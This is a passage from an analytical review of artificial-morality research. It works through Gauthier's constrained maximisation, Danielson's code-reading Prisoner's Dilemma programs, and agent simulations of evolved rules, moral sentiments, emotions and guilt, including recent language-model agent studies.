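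Gauthier calls an agent that reasons like the Foole a straightforward maximiser. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, explains that such an agent picks whatever brings it the most, given what it expects the others to do. A constrained maximiser will instead do its part in a joint plan, even when breaking the plan would bring it more. It does this only if the plan's outcome is nearly fair and leaves little possible benefit unused, and if the others are likely to do their part too. When it expects to meet a straightforward maximiser, it behaves like one itself.

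An agent has a selfish reason to demand fairness. If it accepted any plan that was slightly better for it than not cooperating, others would soon offer it next to nothing. The straightforward maximiser is amoral in the sense used so far, and the constrained maximiser is moral if fairness and keeping agreements count as moral considerations.

### When constraint pays

Suppose an agent gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for being exploited, *c* for mutual cooperation and *n* for mutual non-cooperation, where 0 < *n* < *c* < 1. (Gauthier writes *u″* for *c* and *u′* for *n*.) In the example below, *c* is 2/3, *n* is 1/3, and half the population is constrained.

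If nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart, a straightforward maximiser would do better. It would get 1 from the constrained half and 1/3 from the rest, for an average of 2/3. A constrained agent would average only 1/2, even if it avoided being exploited. But if everyone's disposition were visible, constrained agents would refuse to cooperate with a straightforward maximiser. It would then get 1/3 every time, while constrained agents would still average 1/2. Gauthier thinks that real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty.

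The translucent case needs three probabilities. *r* is the share of constrained agents in the population. *p* is the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other and cooperate. *q* is the chance that a constrained agent fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser, but the maximiser recognises and exploits the constrained agent.

A constrained agent can expect *n* as a baseline. With probability *rp* it meets another constrained agent and they recognise each other, which adds *c* − *n*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* it meets a straightforward maximiser that exploits it, and it loses *n*. Its expected payoff is therefore

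*n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*.

A straightforward maximiser has the same baseline and gains 1 − *n* whenever it exploits a constrained agent, so it can expect

*n* + *rq*(1 − *n*).

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Subtracting *n* from both and dividing by *rq*(*c* − *n*) gives

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n* / [*r*(*c* − *n*)].

This matches the condition that Esmaeili quotes from a 1990 reprint of Gauthier's argument. When *r* is 1/2, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the constrained agent's expected utility is about 0.43 and the straightforward maximiser's is 0.40. The condition is met because *p*/*q* is 4, which exceeds the right-hand side of 3.

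The advantage of constraint depends heavily on how many other agents are constrained. If only a third of the population is, both kinds of agent have an expected utility of about 0.38. Below that share the straightforward maximiser does better, so the first few constrained agents in a population of Fooles would lose by their morality. Even if everyone else were constrained, *p* would have to be more than twice *q* for constraint to be the better choice, because exploiting someone brings twice the gain of cooperating. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, reads Gauthier as showing that constraint is the better choice only if agents identify each other accurately enough and enough of them are constrained.

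Gauthier leaves out one kind of mistake, in which a constrained agent mistakes another constrained agent for a straightforward maximiser and defects against it. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. With the payoffs above, it doesn't weaken Gauthier's case, because one agent gets 1 and the other 0, which averages 1/2, more than the 1/3 the formula assumes.

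Franssen's other, more serious criticism is that the calculation suits only a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers who do not themselves choose rationally. Gauthier does ask what an individual should choose while "taking others' dispositions as fixed" (quoted by Sugden). But if everyone were choosing a disposition, *r* would depend on their choices. If agents tended to switch to whichever disposition does better, a population in the example that started with more than a third constrained would become entirely constrained, and one that started below a third would become entirely straightforward. Both outcomes are stable, and the formula gives an agent no reason to expect the constrained one.

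### Programs that read each other

The philosopher Peter Danielson turned these dispositions into computer programs. In his book *Artificial Morality* (1992), the programs compete in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. Elder (1993), in a hostile review essay, explains that Danielson assumed selfish agents because they are the hardest case, not because he thought people are selfish. If even selfish agents could rationally accept moral constraints, the case for morality would not depend on any moral premise.

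Danielson's programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, so none of them can cooperate in the hope of a later reward. But each program can read the other's code, and even run it, before choosing its move. The unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector ignore this information. The conditional cooperator, Danielson's version of the constrained maximiser, cooperates if the other program would cooperate in response. The reciprocal cooperator, Danielson's own proposal, cooperates only if the other program would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.

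Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, uses two merchants to illustrate the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperators. The conditional cooperator sells at a fair price to every paying customer, while the reciprocal cooperator sells at that price only to customers who bargain.

These rules are hard to program because each agent's decision may depend on the other's. Suppose two conditional cooperators meet, and the first runs the second's code to find out what it will do. That code runs the first's code, which runs the second's again, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. Two programs can also have rules that no pair of moves would satisfy, for example if the first must copy the second's move and the second must do the opposite of the first's.

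The game theorist Nigel Howard had avoided such loops by arranging strategies in levels. One player's strategy responds to the other's moves, and the other's strategy may then respond to that strategy. Philipps counts two rules at the lowest level, four at the next, then sixteen, then 65,536. Mutual cooperation can be stable in Howard's scheme, but one player has to be a level above the other, and nothing determines which player that is.

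In *The Visible Hand of Morality*, Danielson (1988) describes Selfsame Co-operation, a rule for symmetrical agents. Suppose Al and Betty both follow it. Al searches the text of Betty's program, without running it, for a line that commits Betty to cooperate with Al if Al follows the same rule. Betty does the same with Al's program. Each finds the line and cooperates, and the search ends because neither has to carry out the other's instructions. However, a program with a differently written rule would fail the check, even if it would have cooperated. The programs in the 1992 book are likewise approximations of the ideal rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the conditional cooperator still cannot be paired coherently with every possible program.

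Philipps finds a related problem with the reciprocal cooperator. When two of them meet, neither can safely commit to cooperation first, since the other would exploit an unconditional commitment. He suggests that programs with the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule doesn't settle what they do. Danielson had proposed a more restricted version of this default.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the working programs play against each other. With the usual points of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they would score as follows.

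| Program | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

This agrees with the main result of Danielson's tournament, in which moral programs did better than their amoral competitors. The reciprocal cooperator leads the conditional cooperator only because it scores two more points against the unconditional cooperator. Without the unconditional cooperator, each would have 7 points and the defector 3.

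The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, which shares its title with Danielson's book, notes that he expected ethics to make cooperation possible in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, which is considered impossible in game theory, and that later researchers expected less. The standard proof that defection is the better move assumes that neither player's choice can influence the other's. Danielson's programs can read each other, so this assumption doesn't hold for them, and his result doesn't refute the proof.

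The comparison with the unconditional defector is also somewhat unfair, because the defector does not use the other program's code. An amoral program that did might score much better.

### Is the reciprocal cooperator moral?

One can work out what a purely selfish program would do if it knew how its opponent would respond to each of its moves.

- If the opponent cooperates whatever happens, defecting brings 5 points and cooperating 3.
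- If the opponent defects whatever happens, defecting brings 1 and cooperating 0.
- If the opponent does the opposite of what the program does, defecting brings 5 and cooperating 0.
- If the opponent does the same as the program, cooperating brings 3 and defecting 1.

The selfish program should therefore cooperate only in the last case, as the reciprocal cooperator does. The conditional cooperator departs from selfish play only in the first case, where it takes 3 points when it could have had 5. Elder reports that Gauthier and Danielson consider Tit-for-Tat morally neutral because it never limits its pursuit of its own interest. By that standard, the reciprocal cooperator seems morally neutral too.

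Danielson could reply that the reciprocal cooperator does accept a constraint, because it keeps to its rule even when it could gain by defecting at the last moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who show each other their intentions have no reason to expect anyone to keep an intention once that person could gain by dropping it. A program that cannot rewrite itself does not have this problem, but its reliability then comes from how it was built, and a selfish designer who knew that others would read the code would build it the same way.

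Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". According to Philipps, Danielson answered by considering how a whole society of such agents would develop. Conditional cooperators help unconditional ones survive by treating them well, but defectors easily exploit unconditional cooperators.

With the points in the table, everyone in a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators gets 3 points per game, so the share of unconditional cooperators can rise by chance. A defector who enters this population gets 5 points from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each conditional cooperator, which averages more than the cooperators' 3 points once unconditional cooperators are a majority. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving the unconditional cooperators out.

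Philipps compares this policy to a farmer killing all the rabbits in the fields to starve the foxes, an example he credits to Gauthier. Applied to people, the policy would mean getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He concludes that a state following such reasoning would have given up being moral, and that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

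Danielson's argument may well show that exploiting unconditional cooperators can protect a population from defectors. It does not justify the exploitation, because the unconditional cooperators have harmed nobody and suffer all the losses. One could also protect them by teaching them not to cooperate with defectors, which would turn them into conditional cooperators.

Philipps also doubts that the reciprocal rule is always the more rational one. Bargaining takes time, and others have reason to distrust an agent known to exploit people it deals with. He cites Max Weber's view that American department stores succeeded partly because customers could rely on a fixed low price without haggling, a practice Weber traced to religious and moral motives. The tournament points don't account for lost time or distrust. If haggling with every customer cost the reciprocal merchant more than it earned from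 the few who didn't bargain, the conditional merchant would do better.

Honest dealing is less successful in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst outcome for both players is mutual defection, where neither swerves. Philipps points out that a bully, who gives way only to tough opponents, does well in Chicken, although the same rule would be irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if constraint is rational in one kind of conflict, it may not be in another.

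### Agents that fake constraint

A straightforward maximiser does best by appearing constrained without being so. Esmaeili describes two stages in Gauthier's answer to this objection. Gauthier first assumes that everyone is transparent, which makes deception impossible but excludes real agents. He then assumes that agents are translucent, in which case deception is possible and raises *q*.

In the example, with half of the population constrained and *p* at 0.8, a rise in *q* from 0.2 to about 0.27 is enough to remove the advantage of constraint. If straightforward maximisers could imitate constrained agents perfectly, and recognise them as reliably as constrained agents recognise each other, *q* would equal *p*. Constraint could then never be the better choice, whatever the payoffs, because *p*/*q* would be 1 and exploiting someone always brings a larger gain than cooperating.

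Koons (1994) restates the central claim in terms of probability, saying that an agent is more likely to be taken for a constrained maximiser if it is one. This is an empirical claim that could hold for people who blush or hesitate but not for a practised liar. Sugden finds the argument strained here because Gauthier combines a theory of perfect reasoners in an abstract game with informal guesses about how translucent real people are.

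Gauthier replies that agents should train themselves to detect insincerity, and that those who are often deceived have failed to develop this ability and should not blame their acceptance of constraints. But liars can practise too, and the argument does not guarantee that detection will stay ahead of deception. Checking others also takes effort, which would reduce the gains from cooperation.

Danielson's programs cannot misrepresent themselves, because each reads the code that the other will actually run. Outside a tournament, a program might show one set of instructions and follow another. Danielson acknowledged in 1988, before the book appeared, that the reciprocal cooperator still needed testing against the "unexpected deviousness" of tournament entries, and thought that partial transparency could be studied in the same way. To test whether the cooperator withstands such deception, a tournament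 would have to let some programs disguise themselves and lower the others' scores for inspecting them.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses translucency to explain how people behave in experiments. Its players believe that if they decide to switch from cooperating to defecting, the other player may detect the decision, for instance by sensing their guilt. With this assumption, the model reproduces many regularities of human behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. This makes it more plausible that translucency causes cooperation, but players who cooperate only because they fear being noticed are not acting morally.

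### Constraint adopted for gain

Even an agent that sincerely keeps its agreements may have accepted constraints only because doing so benefits it. Elder objects that Danielson's considerations are prudential, not ethical, and that people who call an act good do not mean that it will benefit the agent in the end. Elder sees virtues as part of a good life, not a means to it.

Gauthier separates two levels of choice. As Sugden explains, an agent picks a disposition by its expected payoff, then follows it in particular choices without considering that payoff again. A constrained maximiser that has agreed to help with the harvest doesn't ask on the day whether staying at home would be better. It considers the agreement and its fairness, so the selfish origin of its disposition doesn't disqualify it as a moral agent under the definition used so far. Similarly, the food-store program's concern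 for the other program came from its designers.

Whether an agent that accepts constraints counts as moral depends largely on whether it can reconsider them. A program that recalculated *p*, *q* and *r* every morning, and became a straightforward maximiser whenever the ratio fell too low, would act fairly only on days when fairness served its interests. It would be an amoral calculator that looked slightly further ahead. A program that had adopted constraint permanently would keep its agreements even after the agents around it became less cooperative. It would be a better candidate for a moral agent, but it would sometimes do worse than the first program by the standard originally used to justify constraint.

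Gauthier's moral agent accepts constraints for the gains of cooperation, so it also has no obligation to spare an agent that has nothing to offer it. In the original food store, the program that drew first gained nothing from the other program's survival, so a constrained maximiser in its place could take all ten units.

In *Moral Artifice*, Gauthier (1988) replies to three reviewers and quotes one of them, the philosopher Jean Hampton. Hampton concedes that anyone who believes in the objective value of human beings must explain what reason an agent would have to respect that value. The demand is fair, and Gauthier can at least explain why a selfish agent should care about the agreements it makes. But this leaves open whether his account covers enough of what people call morality.

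### Rules that evolve

Danielson designed the competing programs by hand, whereas Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, let the rules evolve. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells that starts with 200 agents. In each round, food appears in about 6% of the cells. Every agent loses 10 units of health per round, dies if its health reaches zero, and lives for at most 100 rounds. A typical rule might make an agent steal if its health is below 20 and the nearest agent is under ten rounds old.

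Each agent has five to seven such rules, and every rule leads to one of four actions. An agent can wander, forage for up to 20 units of food, steal 25 units of health from another agent, or share a quarter of its own health with another. Agents at least 18 rounds old with at least 50 units of health can mate. Their child gets a random mixture of their rules, with a 2% chance of mutation. No agent calculates its interests or weighs anyone's welfare, so the agents are moral or amoral only in their conduct. Spronck and Berendsen count stealing as destructive egoism and sharing as true altruism.

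Each run lasted 20,000 rounds. The table shows how often adult agents took the three main actions in the last 5,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs in which the society survived. Wandering makes up the rest.

| Condition | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Memory of past dealings | 62.4% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation that can change | 62.3% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
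| Friendly reputation for life after one gift | 55.7% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| Hostile reputation for life after one theft | 70.3% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, parental instinct | 69.5% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, 900 agents, no stealing | 82.1% | not possible | 15.5% |

The basic societies were stable although nearly half of all actions were thefts. Stealing carried no penalty, and more food led to more stealing rather than sharing. Evidently, a society of amoral agents can last in this model. It is less clear whether a more moral society would support more agents, because Spronck and Berendsen compare the conditions by their mix of actions.

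Memory let agents distinguish those who had shared with them from those who had stolen from them, but it produced no significant sharing. Spronck and Berendsen suggest that the agents moved around too much and died too soon to meet the same partners often. Reputation made each agent's record known to everyone, which is roughly the translucency that Gauthier's argument depends on, but there was still almost no sharing as long as a reputation could change.

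When one gift earned an agent a friendly reputation for life, rules evolved for sharing with friendly and neutral agents. But an agent could give once and then steal for the rest of its life, much like a straightforward maximiser pretending to accept constraints. Spronck and Berendsen conclude that stealing was significantly below the baseline in every other condition. In this condition it fell by only 8 percentage points, and the runs varied so widely that the drop is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

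Stealing fell most when a hostile reputation was permanent. Under the evolved rules, agents stole from known thieves, which resembles how constrained maximisers treat straightforward maximisers. Thieves therefore robbed one another and often died before they could mate. Part of the drop may come from the researchers leaving out agents that died before reaching mating age.

The family conditions made children too weak to survive without help, and all 20 societies in the first attempt died out within 150 rounds. Spronck and Berendsen then gave the agents a parental instinct, which made them share with their children whenever none of their rules applied. The societies survived, but no rules for sharing evolved, because the instinct already made parents share.

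In a last attempt, Spronck and Berendsen removed the instinct, filled the grid with 900 agents and made stealing impossible. Only 20 of 2,000 societies survived, and sharing made up about 15% of their actions. When the researchers examined the surviving rules, they found parents behaving altruistically toward their own children. They take the results as support for the idea that evolution can produce a moral sense, though only under very specific conditions. The support is weak, because they had ruled out theft and any society whose parents did not share was bound to die out.

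## Moral sentiments toward one's own group

The parents in Spronck and Berendsen's surviving societies were generous only to their own children. In *Agents with Moral Sentiments in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Exercise* (1997), Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell programmed altruists that favour everyone in their own social group and treat outsiders as outsiders treat them.

The idea came from Matt Ridley's book *The Origins of Virtue* (1996). Ridley's "rational fools" take the largest immediate gain and lose the goodwill they will need later. Moral sentiments, such as generosity and guilt about cheating, keep people from making this mistake even if they never recognize it as one.

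### Emotions as commitments

Ridley drew on the economist Robert Frank, who argued in 1988 that such emotions work as commitment devices, which penalise people for going back on their word. Suppose two people could run a profitable business together, but either could cheat without getting caught. Someone who only calculates will cheat, so nobody who recognises such a person will become their partner, but someone who would feel terrible about cheating can get the partnership. *Contributions to an Anthropological Approach to the Cultural Adaptation of Migrant Agents* (Bordini 1999) summarises the theory as saying that emotions make people feel the distant consequences of their actions in the present. Guilt makes cheating painful at once, and a victim's rage deters it. Because people can recognise emotions, honest people can find each other and avoid dishonest ones.

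Frank's account gives a reason for the translucency that Gauthier needed, since a disposition that consists partly of feelings may show in a person's face. It also explains why people sometimes help others at a loss to themselves. The sentiments that earn trust persist when nobody is watching, so a person may give money to a homeless stranger even if no one else will ever know. Bordini calls this true altruism and wanted to know how it affects the group.

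### The 1997 simulation

The society has twelve agents in three groups of four. One group consists of altruists, one of egoists, and the third has two of each. The program picks pairs at random from the whole society to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for the usual 5, 3, 1 or 0 points. Each player loses one point per game, which represents the effort of dealing with others. An agent with too few points to play is bankrupt and sits out, but it receives one point so that it has enough to play in the next step.

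The egoists always defect. The altruists play Tit-for-Tat with outsiders, but with members of their own group they follow a rule that depends on wealth. An agent is wealthy, medium or poor according to its average points so far. An altruist cooperates with any member of its group, even a known egoist, but defects if it is poor and the other member is wealthy. If the wealthy member is also an altruist, it still cooperates, and the poor one gains 5 points by exploiting it.

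Bazzan and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. The all-egoist group did very well at first, because altruists from other groups cooperated with its members on first meeting them. Once those altruists began to retaliate, the group's score stopped rising, since a player gains one point from mutual defection but loses one for playing. In the long run, the all-altruist group had the most points, followed by the mixed group and then the all-egoist group. Within the mixed group, the egoists beat the altruists, which the researchers had not expected. They explain that these egoists could rely on partners who kept cooperating with them, but point out that every member would have earned more in a group without egoists.

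### What the follow-ups changed

In follow-up work published between 1998 and 2000, the team varied almost everything except the two basic types of agent. Bordini describes 168 configurations, each run 1,000 times, with populations of 12 to 900. In two thirds of them, agents could keep playing while in debt, only 60% or 80% of the agents played at each step, and those sitting out lost half a point. The main results held. *Moral Sentiments in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bordini, Bazzan and colleagues, 2000) concludes that generous agents help their group without giving up too much themselves.

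In some configurations, however, the egoists in a mixed group did best of all when there were very few of them. Each time their share of the group rose by 25 percentage points, they ended with about 36% fewer points on average, because they had fewer altruists to exploit. Some runs also stopped before the altruists in mixed groups had overtaken their egoist partners, although Bordini thought the trend showed they soon would.

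The follow-ups also changed how the program measured wealth. When it averaged each agent's points over the whole run, it classed almost every agent as medium, so altruists cooperated with all partners, and the egoists in mixed groups stayed ahead of them. Another version compared each agent's points over the last ten steps with those of the rest of its group. Poor altruists then sometimes defected against wealthy partners, and altruists no longer trailed the egoists. The society's total fell slightly, because two altruists who cooperate earn 6 points between them, but only 5 if the poor one defects against the wealthy one.

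The 1997 version also averaged wealth over the whole run, so its wealth rule probably made little difference, and the altruists who lost to their egoist partners were in practice unconditional cooperators within the group.

### Separating sentiment from reciprocity

Unlike the egoists, the altruists play Tit-for-Tat with outsiders and are generous to partners, so Tit-for-Tat alone might explain their success. The egoists also represent self-interest poorly, because an agent that cared only about its own points but could foresee retaliation would cooperate with Tit-for-Tat players. Bordini concedes that an egoist might learn to defect only while others still cooperate with it, but wanted short-sighted egoists to study benevolence in their presence.

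One could isolate the effect of the sentiment by comparing two otherwise identical societies, one where altruists play Tit-for-Tat with everyone and one where they are generous within their group. Bordini makes this comparison indirectly. If the altruists had played Tit-for-Tat with everyone, the mixed group would have earned exactly the average of the two uniform groups, but in the simulation it earned more. An altruist and an egoist get 5 points between them when the altruist cooperates, but only 2 when both defect.

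The table shows who gets the extra points in the twelve-agent society, as average points per game, before the fee, once all agents have met. The calculation assumes that an agent is equally likely to meet any of the other eleven, and that generous altruists always cooperate with partners.

| Agent | Altruists play Tit-for-Tat with everyone | Altruists always cooperate with partners |
|---|---|---|
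| **Altruist in all-altruist group** | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| **Altruist in mixed group** | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| **Egoist in mixed group** | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| **Egoist in all-egoist group** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Generosity raises the mixed group's average from 1.45 to 1.73, but only the egoists gain, and part of their gain comes from the altruists. Tit-for-Tat players cooperate with each other anyway, so the all-altruist group gains nothing from its generosity and owes its victory over the egoists to reciprocity. The table also suggests that the egoists in the mixed group came out ahead of their altruist partners because they kept what they took from outsiders at their first meetings. In the long run, both earn at the same rate.

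If an agent that calculates replaces one egoist in the mixed group, it cooperates with the four altruists outside its group, who would otherwise retaliate, and defects against everyone else, including its two generous partners. It averages 2.45 points, while the members of the all-altruist group, who now have one more cooperative opponent, average 2.09. The amoral agent wins as long as its partners keep cooperating. If the altruists played Tit-for-Tat with everyone, it would cooperate with them all and tie with them at 2.09. A simulation that included this agent would not have supported the claim that agents do best by being good.

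The 1997 design also leaves out the part of Frank's theory that explains how moral sentiments benefit those who have them. Agents cannot see what another agent is like before playing, and they cannot refuse a partner, so being an altruist never gets an agent a better partner. Bazzan and colleagues planned to add refusal later. The agents also have no variable for guilt or compassion. Bordini says that "emotion" is only a metaphor here, as "intelligence" is for computers, but also argues that autonomous agents can be coherently altruistic only if their designers model emotions. The simulation cannot support that argument, because a rule about wealth was enough to produce the altruism.

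Whether the altruists are moral depends on whom they deal with. They take partners' need into account, since a poor altruist will not exploit another poor one, but they only play Tit-for-Tat with outsiders, a strategy Gauthier and Danielson considered morally neutral.

### Anger, gratitude and displayed emotion

Some later agents do have variables named after emotions. In *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation*, Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma based on anger and gratitude, without considering payoffs. In *Environmental effects on simulated emotional and moody agents*, Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues used the same scheme in simulated robots that wander and play whoever they meet. Each time an opponent defects, the agent's anger rises by one, and each time an opponent cooperates, its gratitude rises by one. The agent switches to defection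 when its anger reaches a threshold of one, two or three, and switches back to cooperation when its gratitude reaches a threshold.

An agent with both thresholds at one copies its opponent's last move, so if it starts by cooperating, it plays Tit-for-Tat. Higher anger thresholds make it more forgiving. These simulations provide evidence about how much forgiveness helps, but comparing the agents with constant defectors again fails to separate the effects of emotion from those of reciprocity.

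An experiment with human players comes closer to Frank's theory. de Melo, Zheng and Gratch, in *Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents*, had people play the repeated game with two versions of a virtual human. The versions were identical except that one showed gratitude, distress, remorse, reproach and anger on its face, depending on how the game had gone. People cooperated more with the expressive version, which supports the idea that visible emotions attract cooperation. But the virtual human felt none of these emotions, so an amoral machine could presumably get the same benefit by displaying them.

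### Emotions that enforce a queue

*Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) uses emotions to enforce a social norm among 400 agents. Each agent loses one unit of health per step and dies if its health reaches zero, so it needs food from a store that serves eight customers at a time. The norm is to queue, but an agent can push in, which makes others wait longer.

A Noe agent estimates the outcome of each action, including the consequences of keeping or breaking the norm. It then multiplies that estimate by a factor that depends on the emotions other agents around it are expressing. After acting, it registers a positive or negative emotion about its own conduct, and onlookers direct positive or negative emotions at it. Emotions last two steps each and can add up.

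Tzeng and colleagues compared this society with three others. Obedient agents always queue. Anarchic agents push in whenever they cannot get food. Sanctioning agents reward and punish each other and learn from this, but have no emotions. The results are averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps.

| Society | Norm kept | Deaths | Average health | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | always | 55.3 | 79.3 | 8.95 |
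| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.5 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.0 | 8.95 |

The Noe society established the norm after about 100 steps, while the sanctioning society took about 1,500. Until then, sanctioning agents that had not learned to queue pushed ahead of those that had, and many of the agents that queued starved. The survivors were healthier and waited less because there were fewer of them.

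Tzeng and colleagues conclude that sanctions work better in combination with emotions. But unlike the Noe agents, the sanctioning agents also cannot consider the consequences of following or breaking the norm, and the researchers attribute the deaths to this. A fairer baseline would differ from the Noe agents only in lacking emotions. Even the anarchic society, which has neither sanctions nor emotions, lost fewer than half as many agents as the sanctioning one.

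The Noe society performed almost exactly like the obedient one, so the emotions achieved at most what a fixed rule would have. Its slightly lower death toll may be due to starving agents pushing in, since the listed penalty is 500 for dying and only 1 for a violation. A Noe agent gives weight to the norm and to others' reactions, but the list includes nothing for another agent's hunger, so the agent is moral only in a rather thin sense.

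### Emotions added to fixed preferences

Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2023), in *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems*, made a cleaner comparison. Their Svoie agents have emotions and a social value orientation, which is the weight an agent gives to its own and others' welfare. Selfish agents seek the best score for themselves, altruistic agents the best score for the other player, and cooperative agents the highest total. The baseline agents have the same orientations but no emotions, so both groups include moral and amoral agents.

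Pairs of agents play on a board of sixteen coloured squares. Each agent has four coloured chips and spends one to step onto a neighbouring square of the chip's colour. Before they move, one agent proposes a swap of chips, and the other accepts or refuses. An agent scores 1 point for each unused chip and 1.5 for each chip spent, or 3 for each chip spent if it reaches the goal. An agent that spends two chips and has two left therefore scores 8 points if it reaches the goal and 5 if it doesn't.

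A Svoie agent's emotional state starts at 0, moves up by a step when it reaches the goal and down when it misses, and stays between −1 and 1. At 0.5, the agent has a 50% chance of setting aside its usual preferences and looking for a swap that makes the two scores more equal. At −0.5, it has the same chance of trying to get as far ahead of the other player as possible. These chances rise to 100% at 1 and −1. The negative reaction is based on research on "wounded pride". In one set of experiments, people who had spitefully refused a small offer of money were more likely to be spiteful to new partners.

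The main simulations had 300 agents and 1,000 time steps. In a society with equal numbers of all three types, emotions raised the altruists' average score from 9.3 to 14.0 and lowered the selfish agents' from 21.8 to 17.2. The overall average barely changed, from 15.9 to 15.7. Inequality, which Collins and colleagues measured as the spread of scores relative to the average, fell from 0.32 to 0.09. The other three societies each had two types of agent, and in two of them the average score fell slightly but significantly.

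Selfish agents still did best and altruists worst, but the gap was much smaller. Altruists who kept missing the goal stopped giving everything away, and selfish agents who kept reaching it made fairer offers, so the emotions made altruists behave less morally and selfish agents more morally. Part of the narrowing may have little to do with emotion, because agents that spend much of their time following the same two policies will tend to get similar scores. Adding agents that switch to those policies equally often but at random could test this.

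### Emotional states in language-model agents

In newer simulations, language-model agents describe or track emotions in words. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, gave such agents a lasting emotional state, made up of pleasure, arousal and dominance, and linked it to their memories. The agents' emotions became more consistent over time, but they sometimes followed social norms slightly less. The opposite happened in the Noe society, perhaps because Noe agents have emotions only about whether someone has kept the norm. Anger about something else could just as easily lead an agent to break the norm.

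*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compared language-model agents with people in a game where players contribute to a group. People's contributions fell over time in the basic game and in a version with gossip, and rose only when players could also exclude someone. Agents with an added emotion component increased their contributions over time in all three versions, while otherwise similar agents without it showed no trend in the basic game. The emotion component apparently made the agents more cooperative but less accurate as models of people.

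These studies don't settle whether the emotions a model reports affect what it does. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a game in which an onlooker can pay to punish someone for unfairness, and randomly assigned 4,068 language-model agents either to report their feelings during the task or not to. It concludes that the models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used a gambling task that involved no one else's welfare, and found that inducing an emotion had no stable average effect. The models' own randomness outweighed the emotion's effect in most comparisons, so single runs with and without the emotion could easily differ by chance.

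## Guilt as a cost the agent pays after doing wrong

Nothing in Bazzan and colleagues' agents represented guilt. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave their agents an explicit guilt variable and worked out when such agents can compete with agents that lack it. It isn't obvious that they can, because a guilty agent gives up points that nobody else receives.

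### The guilt level, the threshold and the cost

Each agent has a guilt level *g*, which starts at zero and rises by one when the agent does something it counts as wrong. When *g* reaches the agent's threshold *G*, the agent can relieve its guilt by apologising or punishing itself. It then loses γ points, and *g* falls by one. Unemotional agents never do this because their threshold is infinite, while guilt-prone agents have a threshold of zero and can do it after a single wrong.

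Pereira and colleagues built on a 2009 design for battlefield robots by Ronald Arkin and a colleague. In that design, a robot's guilt rises when it uses lethal force wrongly, and past a threshold the robot can no longer use lethal force. A guilty agent in the 2017 model instead loses points, and may or may not change its conduct.

The agents repeatedly play the donation game, a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that cooperates loses *c* and gives its partner a larger benefit *b*. Two cooperators get *b* − *c* each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets *b* while its partner loses *c*. A match lasts Ω rounds. The examples below use *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and Ω = 10.

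In the first version of the model, a guilt-prone agent feels guilty after any defection, whatever its partner does. If it defects once, incurs the guilt cost γ and cooperates from then on, an unemotional defector will exploit it in the other nine rounds. Defectors dominated the population at every guilt cost.

In the second version, an agent feels guilty about defecting only if its partner cooperated or showed guilt about its own defection. If the partner defects and shows no guilt, the agent keeps defecting and loses no payoff to guilt. Pereira and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that guilt about harming someone makes sense only if that person isn't trying to harm you too, and they give war as an example. Guilt can now succeed against both kinds of defector, those that feel guilt and those that don't, if γ lies between *c* and (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*), or between 1 and 9 in the example.

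A higher threshold narrows this range. An agent with *G* = 4 defects five times before it reforms, which leaves fewer rounds of cooperation to recover the cost. The upper limit becomes (Ω − *G* − 1)(*b* − *c*), or 5 in the example.

### Six types of agent

Finding out whether a partner feels guilty takes effort, but the 2017 model let agents do it without losing any payoff. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, subtract γ<sub>s</sub> from an agent's payoff for checking. They call guilt that depends on the partner "social" and guilt that doesn't "non-social", and they include both in the same population.

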